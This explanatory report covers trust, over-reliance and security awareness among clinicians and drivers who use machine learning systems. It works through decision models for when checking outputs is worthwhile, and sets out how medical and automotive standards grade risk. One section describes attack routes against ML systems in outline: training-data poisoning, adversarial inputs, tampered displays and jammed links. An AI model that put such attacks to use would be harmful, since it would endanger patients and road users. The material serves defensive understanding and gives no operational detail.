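# Trust and security awareness among users of machine learning in health care and automated driving

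## The users, the systems and the terms

Machine learning is a way of building software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use it to mark suspicious spots on scans, flag patients who are getting worse and answer doctors' questions. Carmakers use it to recognize lanes, signs and other road users, so that a car can steer and brake by itself for part or all of a trip. In both fields, much of the case for safety depends on a person noticing when the software is wrong, as it sometimes will be.

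A machine learning system can be wrong by accident, because of an unusual patient or a worn lane marking, or because someone tampered with it. In *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, a survey from Canada's National Research Council, Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021) argued that security and trust belong together because a system that resists attacks can earn its users' trust, and users who trust it can help defend it by responding properly to attacks. How much users should trust a system depends on their position and on *task criticality*, meaning how much harm an error in the task can do and how hard it is to correct in time.

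### In the clinic

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives a clinician a finding, a warning or a recommendation about a patient. Of the users in this report, a radiologist who reads a mammogram with AI marks on it is in about the best position to check the software. She can look at the scan before she turns the marks on, disagree with a mark, call up last year's images or ask a colleague, and an extra two minutes rarely hurts the patient. She is more likely to miss a tumor the software hasn't marked, because nothing on the screen prompts her to look again.

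A doctor who consults a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions in writing) has less evidence to judge the answer by, because it comes as fluent prose with no image to compare it with. He can check a dose against a reference book or a diagnosis against the patient's chart, but he has to decide to do so, and he cannot tell from the wording whether a confident answer is right. The patient has even less evidence. She may see only the conclusion, or wear a device at home that either raises an alarm or stays quiet, and if she doubts the result, she can only consider her own symptoms or phone someone.

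Some clinical systems act by themselves. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction*, guidance on AI in health care, describes an infusion pump that doses insulin in intensive care. When the pump predicts that it will lose control of the patient's blood sugar, it sounds an alarm for the nurse to take over, and she can review its dosing history and forecast. As both user and supervisor, the nurse has to know how to load the syringe and recognize when the patient's condition has moved outside what the pump can handle.

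### In the car

Drivers of automated cars face much the same handover problem, with less time. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into *SAE levels* from 0 to 5, which it defines in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the car gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking. Level 1 adds steering or speed control, and Level 2 provides both. The person is still driving at all three levels. At Levels 3 to 5 the system does all the driving while it is on, under limited conditions at Levels 3 and 4 and everywhere at Level 5.

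Level 2 drivers "must constantly supervise", according to the SAE chart reprinted in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). They have the wheel, the pedals and a view of the road, so they can correct an error within a second or so if they are looking, but they may get no prompt to look.

A Level 3 driver may look away, but must drive when the system requests it. This return from automated to manual control is a *takeover*. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a summary of the SAE standard, the system must determine whether it is about to leave the conditions it can handle or has suffered a relevant failure, and if so, issue a timely request. An older edition of the standard, SAE International (2016), had the system keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. The system issues a request only if it detects its own trouble, which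 is a security weakness. For example, a camera system that misreads an altered sign with full confidence does not issue one.

Drivers of Level 3 cars are also scarce. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in the 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its own from the S-Class and EQS. Until recently these systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and worked only in good weather on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Hands-free Level 2 systems, which the trade calls "Level 2+", are spreading faster.

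A robotaxi passenger has no duty to drive. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) puts Waymo's cars at Level 4 and describes Level 5 as hard to achieve. A passenger who thinks the car is misbehaving can ask for a stop or call the operator, but she cannot brake. Help may come from a *remote assistant*, who advises a car that cannot resolve a situation. Since its 2021 revision, the SAE standard has distinguished this role from that of a remote driver, who steers the car (Assembly, *SAE revises levels of vehicle automation*). Like the radiologist, the remote assistant is a trained professional, but she sees only what the communication link carries. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry program, published guidance on training these assistants, covering qualification, refresher courses, interface design and the operators' well-being (AVSC, 2026).

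### Trust, reliance and awareness

People use the word "trust" for a feeling, a decision and an act. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates these using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior when circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and either can occur without the other. For example, a nurse may trust a pump but have no time to set it up, and a driver who distrusts his lane-keeping system may leave it on because he is exhausted.

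Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that researchers still confuse trust with reliance and share no single definition of appropriate trust. They also describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. So a questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of what people will do.

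The table follows a radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and a driver with a Level 2 system. Both are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Radiologist | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The attitude that a system will do its job in a situation where it might fail | She expects the marks to catch most tumors, though some may slip through | He expects the car to hold its lane, though it might lose the markings |
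| Reliance | Accepting the system's output or leaving it in control | She passes quickly over unmarked areas | He leaves the system on |
| Over-reliance | Accepting output, or leaving the system in control, when it is wrong and checking would have been warranted | She signs off a scan with an unmarked tumor, without the second look she had time for | He reads a message while the car drifts toward a barrier |
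| Under-reliance | Rejecting or switching off a system that would have done better than the user alone | Tired of false marks, she turns them off and misses a tumor they would have shown | After one needless braking he turns the system off, then wanders out of his lane at night |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand | She trusts the marks less on dense tissue, where the software does worse | He trusts the car on a clear motorway and not at roadworks |
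| Automation bias | The tendency to follow automated advice against other evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag | She talks herself out of a correct reading because the software disagrees | He doubts the brake lights he can see because the display shows a clear lane |
| Situation awareness | Perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next | She notices a scan with no marks, realizes that the software did not run and expects the same of the next one | He sees brake lights, understands that traffic has stopped and foresees that his car will not stop in time |

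Over-reliance and under-reliance correspond roughly to what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in 1997. Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. The table's definition of over-reliance is narrower than everyday usage. It applies only where checking was warranted, which depends on the stakes, the time available and the chance of catching the error, so it excludes a passenger who could not have spotted the fault.

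Disuse often starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of these to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one scan in 1,000 shows a certain disease, and the software catches every case but also flags one healthy scan in 100. It will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. A clinician who starts to ignore the alarms is reacting to how often they are false, even if she is wrong to ignore them.

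Over-reliance results when a user gives in to the tendency called automation bias. In the University of York's example, the insulin pump has managed patients with sepsis well before, but fails to detect that one of them needs tighter control of blood sugar. Its good record makes the failure hard to catch. Trusting people are not necessarily bad supervisors, however. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

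Calibration also involves *temporal specificity*, Lee and See's term for how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in a system's capability. A driver whose trust reflects only the system's long-run average reliability will trust it appropriately on nearly every trip. But an attack can make reliability collapse instantly while barely changing that average, so the driver will keep trusting the system as much as before.

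A driver needs situation awareness to notice the collapse. The three-part definition of situation awareness comes from *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995), which identified attention and working memory as critical limits on it. A driver who is busy with his phone is already using some of both.

### Two meanings of "required trust"

A hospital that asks how much trust a new device requires may mean how much people must trust the device before they will use it. Much of the research that Xiong and colleagues surveyed concerns this question. Older people's top concern about assistive technology was privacy, followed by trust, and users trusted a connected health system more when they believed they controlled who could see their data. The hospital may instead mean how much people should rely on the device, given how reliable it is. That depends on the device,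 and reassuring users does not change it.

The answers can conflict. For example, a nurse may need to persuade a reluctant patient to wear a home heart monitor that catches eight of ten dangerous episodes. The nurse explains that the patient's data will stay private, that she can take the monitor off whenever she likes and that it has helped other people. This raises her trust, and without that trust she won't wear the monitor or benefit from it. Once she is wearing it, the nurse needs to lower her trust by explaining that it misses two episodes in ten, so she should call an ambulance if her chest hurts, even if the monitor is silent. A patient who hears only the reassurances may be satisfied with the monitor but stay at home during a heart attack.

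*Trust Us*, a paper that models trust in AI, proposes that people weigh their trust, which is an attitude, against the risk they perceive, and that the result is their willingness to use the system. A nurse can therefore persuade a patient to wear a monitor just by making the risk seem smaller, without giving her a better idea of what it detects. High adoption is thus poor evidence that users trust a system for good reasons.

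### Where an attacker can get in

*Security awareness* means knowing that someone can attack the system, what an attack may look like and what to do about it. An attack can start in several places, and the user can see only some of them.

- **Training data.** The attacker slips false examples into the material from which the model learns, and the model carries the error from then on.
- **Input.** The attacker changes what the system looks at, such as a scan or a road sign. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. Xiong and colleagues cite work in which a change to a single pixel was enough to change how a model classified an image.
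- **Model.** The attacker tampers with the trained model, or steals a copy and uses it to prepare other attacks.
- **Display.** The user gets false information from the screen even though the rest of the system may be sound. Linkov, Zámečník and colleagues (2019), in *Human Factors in the Cybersecurity of Autonomous Vehicles*, mention a hijacked tire-pressure monitor that hides a leak.
- **Communication link.** The attacker falsifies, jams or blocks messages. Linkov and colleagues describe a form in which a message disappears and the car gets no sign that anything is missing.

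Most of these attacks can produce a *silent failure*, a fault or attack that the system does not alert the user to. An *explicit failure* is obvious to the user, as when a ransom message fills the screen. Users don't need training to notice a ransom message, but they may need it to know how to respond at 110 km/h.

Xiong and colleagues also distinguish attacks that make a system miss things from attacks that flood it with false detections. The first kind harms patients when a radiologist over-relies on the software's marks and overlooks a tumor it missed. The second kind pushes her toward under-reliance. If she switches the software off, the attacker has disabled it without making it miss anything.

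### What researchers had not studied by 2021

In 2019, Linkov and colleagues reviewed how psychology could help counter attacks on automated vehicles and found research on how people behave toward autonomous driving "nearly absent". It was not known how people act during an attack, or how a car should tell an inexperienced driver that one is under way and what to do about it. The reviewers had to draw on other fields, including email experiments in which people opened malicious messages more often when such messages were rare. That finding is a concern for automated driving because drivers may never have experienced an attack.

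They also ranked the research needs by SAE level. Behavior during an attack was a low priority at Levels 0 and 1 and a high one from Level 2 upward. How much multitasking is acceptable rose to high priority at Levels 3 and 4 and fell back to low at Level 5. They cautioned that a security measure can make a car less safe. For example, a steering wheel that locks during an attack locks out both the attacker and the driver. They added that cybersecurity experts may overstate the threat.

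Two years later, Xiong and colleagues reported finding no studies on how trust in autonomous vehicles could help users react to an attack appropriately and in time, or on how people react while riding in a vehicle under attack. They worried that users might ignore or override warnings, and pointed out that test drivers, unlike ordinary owners, are trained to take back control. They knew of experiments by friendly hackers but of no real attack on an autonomous vehicle. On health care, they cited a review that found most articles on the security of hospital information systems dealt with the technology.

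The two reviews are not quite independent, because Xiong and colleagues relied largely on Linkov and colleagues, and on a 2017 survey by Parkinson and others, when they reported a gap in research on people's reactions. Still, no one seems to have contradicted the reviews at the time, and much of the research on drivers under attack is newer than either.

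## How much checking a task calls for

A doctor whose trust is well calibrated can rightly believe that a program gets one answer in twenty wrong and still not know which answers to check. She should spend less time checking a follow-up date than the dose of a blood thinner, because the right amount of checking also depends on how much harm an error could do and how much effort the check takes. A short calculation combines these factors.

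### The checking rule

Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong and *H* the harm that follows if the user acts on a wrong one. A user who accepts everything can expect harm of p × H per case. A check costs her *c* in time and effort and catches a share *d* of the errors. The errors she misses still do p × (1 − d) × H of expected harm. Checking is the better choice when

p × (1 − d) × H + c < p × H,

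which simplifies to

**p × d × H > c.**

The left side of the inequality is the harm the check prevents. Harm and cost must be in the same unit, such as money. The inequality also specifies precisely what "checking was warranted" means in the definition of over-reliance.

In an invented example, a hospital program recommends drug doses and follow-up dates, and 5% of each are wrong (p = 0.05). A doctor's check takes effort equivalent to 5 units of harm and catches 60% of the errors (d = 0.6). A wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a serious bleed, so H = 1,000, and a check averts 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30 units of harm. A wrong follow-up date is a nuisance, so H = 50, and a check averts 0.05 × 0.6 × 50 = 1.5 units, which doesn't justify the effort. Even a doctor who caught every wrong date would avert only 2.5 units per check. The doctor should therefore check the doses but not the dates,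 because wrong doses do more harm, even though the program is equally reliable at both.

She will accept some wrong dates this way, but that doesn't make her decision a bad one. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) gives the example of an AI that is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. When accepting its answers unchecked is the best choice available, even a perfectly calibrated user accepts errors. A researcher who only counts accepted errors will overstate how badly people decide.

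A check can be worth doing and still leave the patient at risk. The doctor misses four in ten wrong doses, so 20 units of expected harm per case remain after her check. Reducing that harm requires a better program or a better check.

### What published models add

Human-factors researchers have weighed errors this way for decades. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the prior probability of a failure, and the benefits of right decisions and harms of wrong ones.

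The checking rule doesn't account for false alarms. If the doctor also overturns 3% of the correct doses, and each needless change does 1,000 units of harm, she adds 0.95 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 28.5 units of harm, nearly as much as the 30 she averts. Suspicion therefore helps her patients only if she can tell wrong doses from right ones.

The closest published match to the rule comes from Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Their worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI unchecked, or hand it over and verify the result. They call the net gain from verifying the "verification surplus". In words, it is

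chance that the AI is wrong × share of errors found × (stakes × chance that the worker's own attempt succeeds − cost of redoing the task) − cost of verifying.

This also accounts for the fact that finding an error doesn't fix it. If the doctor's own dose is right 80% of the time and takes her 20 units to work out, her check averts 0.05 × 0.6 × (800 − 20) = 23.4 units instead of 30. That is still far more than the 5 units the check takes.

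Huang and colleagues also found that a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, because in their model partial delegation is almost never the best choice. Two doctors of nearly equal skill may therefore rely on the same program to very different degrees, and both may be acting rationally.

To show how hospital data could be used in the model, they took 38 cases from one clinician in a chest X-ray dataset and inferred a detection rate of 0.093. They counted a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 findings, and they presented the exercise as an illustration, not a validation of the model. A doctor with that detection rate would avert only 4.65 units by checking a dose, slightly less than her cost of 5, so the check wouldn't be worthwhile despite the high stakes.

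In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) addressed how to measure reliance from what people did. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its answer differs from her own. They compare her payoff with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

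Separating how often people follow an AI from which questions they follow it on changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt much more, so telling them to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem.

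The framework of Guo and colleagues assumes that people have already formed their own answer, and its payoffs leave out the effort this took. It therefore measures how well someone chooses between their own answer and the model's. The checking rule covers whether forming their own answer was worth the effort.

To choose which outputs to check thoroughly, users need some sign of which ones are doubtful. *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, a 2026 paper on weak and strong verification, analyzes a quick check that estimates the probability that an answer is right. The best policy is to accept answers above one threshold, reject those below a lower one, and use a thorough check only for those in between. If the thorough check is perfect and takes 5 units, the doctor would accept a dose without it only if the dose were at least 99.5% likely to be right. For a follow-up date, 90% would be enough. The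 policy fails if an attacker can make a wrong answer look certain, because the user then uses the thorough check only on other answers.

People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance fell when the AI's explanation was easier to check and when correct answers paid more. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes but helped on harder ones, where they saved more effort. Some over-reliance therefore comes from people choosing how much effort to make, and designers can change that choice. But working on mazes is very different from working on a hospital ward, and people who check more when it is easier or more rewarding may still check far too little.

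### When someone alters the cases

An attacker adds a second source of errors. Let *a* be the share of cases that the attacker alters, *s* the probability that an alteration produces a wrong output, and *d1* the probability that the user catches it. If failed attacks leave the output correct, the harm that a check averts becomes

**[(1 − a) × p × d + a × s × d1] × H.**

Attacks warrant their own detection rate. Suppose the program uses patients' weights to calculate doses of a blood thinner, and an intruder changes those weights in the hospital's records. The doctor checks the dose against a reference book, but she uses the same false weight, so the dose appears correct. She catches the error only if she sees that the patient can't weigh the recorded 110 kg.

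*Systems with Human Monitors* models this dependence mathematically, with a person and an automated monitor watching noisy, partly correlated channels. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the person's monitoring strategy interacted with the machine's alarm threshold. The doctor's detection rate therefore depends on her skill and also on whether she has any evidence that the program didn't use.

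The table continues the dose example, with H = 1,000 and s = 0.7. The doctor catches 30% of the wrong doses that the intruder causes (d1 = 0.3), except in the last row, where she catches 2%. The figures are invented and show expected harm per case in arbitrary units.

| Share of cases altered | Harm with no check | Harm the check averts | Harm that slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 20 |
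| 1 in 1,000 | 50.7 | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| 1 in 5 | 180 | 66 | 114 |
| 1 in 5, nearly undetectable | 180 | 26.8 | 153.2 |

A rare attack barely changes the case for checking the dose. The doctor already had good reason to check, and the attack adds 0.2 units to the harm her check averts. When the intruder alters one case in five, her check is worth more than twice as much as before, but her patients are in much greater danger, and the share of harm she averts falls from 60% to 37%.

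If she can rarely detect the false weights, the check is worth less than it was without an attack, even though the total harm has more than tripled. This happens whenever s × d1 is smaller than p × d, which here means a detection rate below about 4%. Asking her to be more careful would achieve little, so the hospital has to secure the records or stop using the program.

She could also weigh each patient again. If this takes another 5 units and exposes every false weight that her first check missed, it averts a × 0.7 × 0.7 × 1,000 units, or 490 × a. Reweighing is therefore worthwhile once the intruder alters more than about 1% of cases. It averts 98 units if one case in five is altered, but only about half a unit if one in 1,000 is, which is too little to justify doing it routinely.

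Security awareness helps the doctor here mainly by letting her recognize when to start weighing patients. She needs to know that someone can alter a record, that weights which don't fit the patients are a sign of tampering, and that weighing a patient will show whether the recorded weight is right. None of this requires her to treat every dose as a possible attack.

These figures are for an intruder who picks cases at random. A real one might choose the patients whom a wrong dose would hurt most, or the ward where nobody checks. The hospital's average attack rate would then be a poor estimate of the risk to any particular patient.

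### When the driver has only seconds

The doctor can finish her check before anyone takes the drug, but a driver has to notice an error and act before the car hits something. For him, *d* is the chance of doing both in time. MITRE, an American research organization, cites a 1976 analysis by Curry and Gai that divides the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. A driver who succeeds at each step two times in three will complete all three about 30% of the time. To reach 90%, he needs to succeed at each step about 97% of the time.

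In another invented example, a car's automation makes a dangerous error with a probability of 0.00001 in any minute, and the resulting crash does 1,000,000 units of harm. The expected harm from leaving the system unwatched is therefore 10 units a minute. For the driver, the effort of monitoring it is equivalent to 4 units of harm a minute. If he catches 90% of the errors in time, monitoring averts 9 units a minute and is worth the effort. If he catches only 30%, because errors leave him too little time to react, monitoring averts 3 units a minute, which is less than the 4 units of effort it takes.

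A driver who detects only 30% of the errors can't be the safeguard, even though the crash is just as bad. If he watches faithfully, 7 of the 10 units still remain. With these numbers, monitoring is worthwhile only if he catches more than 40% of the errors. A legal duty to supervise doesn't raise that share, but more warning time, a lower speed or a second system that stops the car might.

He can also drive the car himself, which corresponds to manual work in the model of Huang and colleagues. At a detection rate of 30%, using the automation means a loss of 10 units a minute if he doesn't watch it and 11 if he does, counting his attention. He should switch the system off if driving by hand means a loss of less than 10 units in effort and expected crashes. At a detection rate of 90%, the loss with watched automation is only 5 units a minute, so he should drive by hand only if that loss is below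 5.

In a review of human factors in attacks on AI, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, reported that people inspect outputs more closely when mistakes are costly but tend to follow the AI under tight deadlines. An attacker who can choose the timing would therefore benefit from acting when a driver has little time to check, such as just before a bend.

### Errors that many people share

The calculation so far treats each case separately, but a bad software update can reach every patient in a hospital or every car in a fleet.

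The follow-up dates weren't worth checking at H = 50. Now suppose an update has a 5% chance of giving 1,000 patients the wrong date. One check has a 60% chance of exposing the fault and could protect all of them if the doctor reports it in time. The check would then avert an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × 50 × 1,000 = 1,500 units of harm and use up 5 units. The advice to let low-stakes outputs through therefore fails when one error can affect many people. An individual doctor may still be right not to check every date, but someone should check a sample after each update and be able to stop the program.

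Expected values also don't show how bad the worst case can be. If the program makes independent errors in 5% of cases, about 50 patients in 1,000 will get a wrong output. If there is instead a 5% chance of a fault that affects every patient, all 1,000 will get a wrong output if it occurs, and none will otherwise. The average is 50 in both cases. But a hospital that can treat 50 bleeding patients over a year may be unable to treat 1,000 in a week, so errors that occur together do more harm per patient. This strengthens the case for checking high-stakes outputs.

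A second opinion helps less if it comes from the same source as the first. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a mathematical model of scientists who read and write papers with AI, shows that everyone who uses the same AI summary shares any error in it. In the model, if careful papers are right 75% of the time, a wrong AI answer becomes the majority view once more than a third of papers repeat it. A doctor who asks a colleague to check a program's suggested dose should find out whether the colleague got the answer from the same program.

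### Users who don't know the error rate

Most users don't know *p*, but they can often decide whether to check without an exact figure. Checking is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*d* × *H*). That threshold is 0.8% for the blood thinner and 17% for the follow-up date. A doctor who knows only that the program errs between 1% and 10% of the time should check the dose and not the date. If *H* were 200, the threshold would be about 4%, and she would need a better estimate of *p*.

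That estimate has to come from cases in which someone verified the answer. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recommends estimating an AI's error profile from data that include both the AI's report and a human-verified label, such as pilot data. Everyday experience is a poor substitute because users miss some errors. If five doses in 100 are wrong, a doctor who catches 60% of errors will see three, and one who never checks may see almost none.

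Biswas built this problem into a simulation of 400 people who could work alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learned the truth about the AI only when they verified, and unverified use left them too optimistic. When they could also see their peers accepting answers unchecked, which made doing the same more attractive, a severity-weighted measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.3 to 0.5. Making verification visible reversed the collapse in checking. The simulation shows that such a spiral is possible, but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

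The effect of an error in estimating *p* depends on its direction. In Huang and colleagues' model, overestimating the AI's accuracy led to more delegation and worse results for the institution, while underestimating it led to more manual work and reduced both the gains and the losses from AI.

The share of cases under attack is harder to estimate than the ordinary error rate, because an attacker can change it overnight. Pilot data from a year without attacks can't show whether one will start tomorrow. Users can still work out beforehand how common attacks would have to be to justify an extra check, as with the 1% threshold for weighing patients again. They can also agree on what evidence would make them start checking.

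### Tired users

Fatigue lowers the detection rate and makes each check feel like more effort. Checking the blood thinner is still worthwhile when the doctor is quite tired. If her detection rate falls from 60% to 20% by the end of a shift, the check still averts 10 units of harm for 5 units of effort, and it stops being worthwhile only below 10%. The driver has much less room for fatigue, since monitoring stops being worthwhile once he catches fewer than 40% of the errors.

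The driver also gets almost no practice at catching dangerous errors. If the system makes one in 100,000 minutes, someone who drives for an hour a day will wait about four and a half years on average for the first. On every trip until then, watching will seem pointless. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating industrial processes may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them, and discusses the practice of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. A single detection rate for a whole journey hides this problem, so the rule should use the rate that the driver can sustain after an uneventful hour.

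A person who looks less often isn't necessarily complacent, since looking takes attention away from other tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets a benchmark by calculating the best way for people in a flight simulation to divide their attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, and participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. In the checking rule, however, better reliability always weakens the case for looking. The results may be compatible if a glance takes so little effort, and a missed failure does so much harm, that frequent glances remain worthwhile over the whole range of reliability.

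A tired doctor may also have 40 doses to review and time for only 20 checks. She should begin with the checks that prevent the most harm per minute, and some that meet the rule individually will have to wait. Huang and colleagues found that limits on time or attention can lead workers to verify less or to delegate the task.

### When someone else bears the harm

The doctor spends the 5 units on a check that protects the patient from a bleed. If a wrong dose causes the doctor 100 units of harm, through distress and reprimands, a check averts 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of harm to her and isn't worth making from her point of view, even though it averts 30 units of harm to the patient. Huang and colleagues identify this gap as a reason why AI can make a worker less valuable to an institution, even when she acts rationally and knows exactly how accurate the AI is. A more accurate AI can make matters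 worse, because people who are poor at spotting errors may be tempted to hand over work that they used to do well.

In the model, paying workers for verification that the institution could observe narrowed the gap by leading more of them to verify. The effect of a fixed bonus for successful work depended on the worker's abilities.

A check can also burden other people. If spending five extra minutes on one dose delays treatment for a patient in the next room, *c* should include that delay, which in an emergency department could outweigh the 30 units that the check averts.

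The rule therefore holds only if *H* and *c* include everyone's losses, and users have little reason to count them all. Suppose a driver catches 90% of errors but counts only 40% of the harm of a crash because he leaves out the harm to pedestrians. He will value his monitoring at 3.6 units a minute, less than the 4 units he gives up by watching the road, so he will look at his phone. This is a reason to have someone other than the user grade the harm, as regulators do, using categories instead of units.

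## How standards and regulators grade tasks and assign duties to the user

Regulators can't work out the harm of every wrong dose or every drift across a lane, so they sort products and hazards into a few grades. The higher the grade, the more the manufacturer must do to show that the product is safe. Users seldom see the grade, but it depends partly on what the scheme's writers expect users to catch. Medical and automotive schemes treat this expectation very differently.

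### Grading medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts software into four categories, of which IV has the highest impact. The category depends on the patient's condition and on what the clinician uses the output for.

| What the software does | Patient in critical condition | Patient in serious condition | Patient in non-serious condition |
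|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Only informs | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or fast action is vital to prevent death or lasting disability. In a serious condition, treatment still matters a great deal but is usually less urgent. Software that treats or diagnoses leads to action immediately or soon. Software that drives clinical management guides the next step, for example by helping with a diagnosis or sorting patients by urgency (*triage*). Software that only informs does not lead to prompt action.

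A program that examines brain scans as they arrive and alerts a specialist to a possible stroke belongs in IMDRF's Category III, because stroke is a critical condition and the alert is a form of triage. IMDRF assigns Category IV to a program that distinguishes a blocked vessel from a bleed so that doctors can choose the treatment.

The manufacturer's statement of intended use determines which of the two categories a product falls into, even if the algorithm is the same. A doctor who takes the absence of an alert to mean that the patient isn't having a stroke is therefore using a Category III product for a Category IV task, but the product remains in Category III. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a real program of this kind, Viz.AI's ContaCT. It ran alongside the normal reading of scans, so a radiologist still looked at those it hadn't flagged, though perhaps later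 than the patient needed.

IMDRF lists the user's ability to detect a wrong output among the things that affect patient safety, but doesn't make it a separate grading factor. Instead, the definitions of the patient's condition partly account for it. In a critical condition the user may have no time to reflect, while treatment in a serious condition is slower and gives the user a chance to spot the error. If the software is for lay people who have no professional support, a serious condition is treated as critical. Beyond this, how easily the user can check an output doesn't affect the category. A stroke program that outlines the suspected clot gets the same category as one that only sounds an alarm, although a specialist can check the outline much more easily.

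The 2014 scheme is a shared vocabulary, not a law. IMDRF (2025) built on it with a document on software-specific risk, which includes examples of linking a program's features to its risks.

### Grading a car's faults

Carmakers grade hazards instead of whole products. The international standard ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, uses three ratings:

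- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that people may well not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E4 means more than 10% of driving time.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and describes how many drivers or other road users could avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

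Together, the three ratings give an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. If none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

The next table gives example ratings for a system that keeps a car in its lane on a fast road. A manufacturer would have to justify its own ratings.

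| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers toward other traffic with more force than the driver can resist | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Steers toward other traffic, but with so little force that almost anyone can hold the wheel | S3 | E4 | C1 | ASIL B |
| Stops steering in a bend without warning; the driver has his hands on the wheel | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
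| Stops steering in a bend without warning; the driver has his hands off and reacts late | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |

The crash is equally bad in every row, so the driver's assumed ability accounts for all the differences. In the checking rule, severity corresponds to H and controllability to d. The driver's assumed ability also affects the standard's engineering requirements. One target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours at ASIL D, but fewer than one per 10 million hours at ASIL B or C. A manufacturer who can argue that drivers will cope may therefore accept a failure rate ten times as high.

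The evidence for that argument can be weak. For C2, ISO 26262 accepts a trial in which 20 out of 20 drivers control the fault. This result shows only that at least about 85% of drivers would control it, with 95% confidence. To show that 99% would, with the same confidence, a manufacturer would need 299 successes in a row. According to the standard, such a test may not be feasible.

Engineers must also assume that the driver is licensed, fit to drive and obeying the law, although they have to consider foreseeable misuse. A driver who has supervised a reliable system for an hour may meet all three conditions and still react slowly, as experiments on supervising drivers have found. A C1 rating that holds for an alert driver may therefore be wrong for a driver in that state.

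### Grading attacks

Carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, for attacks, which ISO 26262 doesn't cover. They rate an attack's feasibility from very low to high, and its impact on each of safety, money, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. In an example matrix in the standard that combines the two ratings, a severe impact gives a risk value of 2 if feasibility is very low and 5, the maximum, if it is high.

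If an attacker breaks into the lane-keeping system over the mobile network and steers the car into traffic, the safety impact is severe. The operational impact might be major and the financial impact moderate, while privacy is hardly affected. The safety impact therefore determines the highest risk value.

Feasibility is harder to rate, and the standard accepts several methods. One method uses the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that the attacker needs. If an attack would take an expert nearly six months but require only public information and ordinary tools, its feasibility is rated low and the risk value is 3. Another method uses only where the attacker can launch the attack from. An attack over a network is rated high, and the risk value is 5. The first method also gives a high rating if someone publishes a tool that can carry out the attack in an afternoon, so a rating can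 suddenly become outdated.

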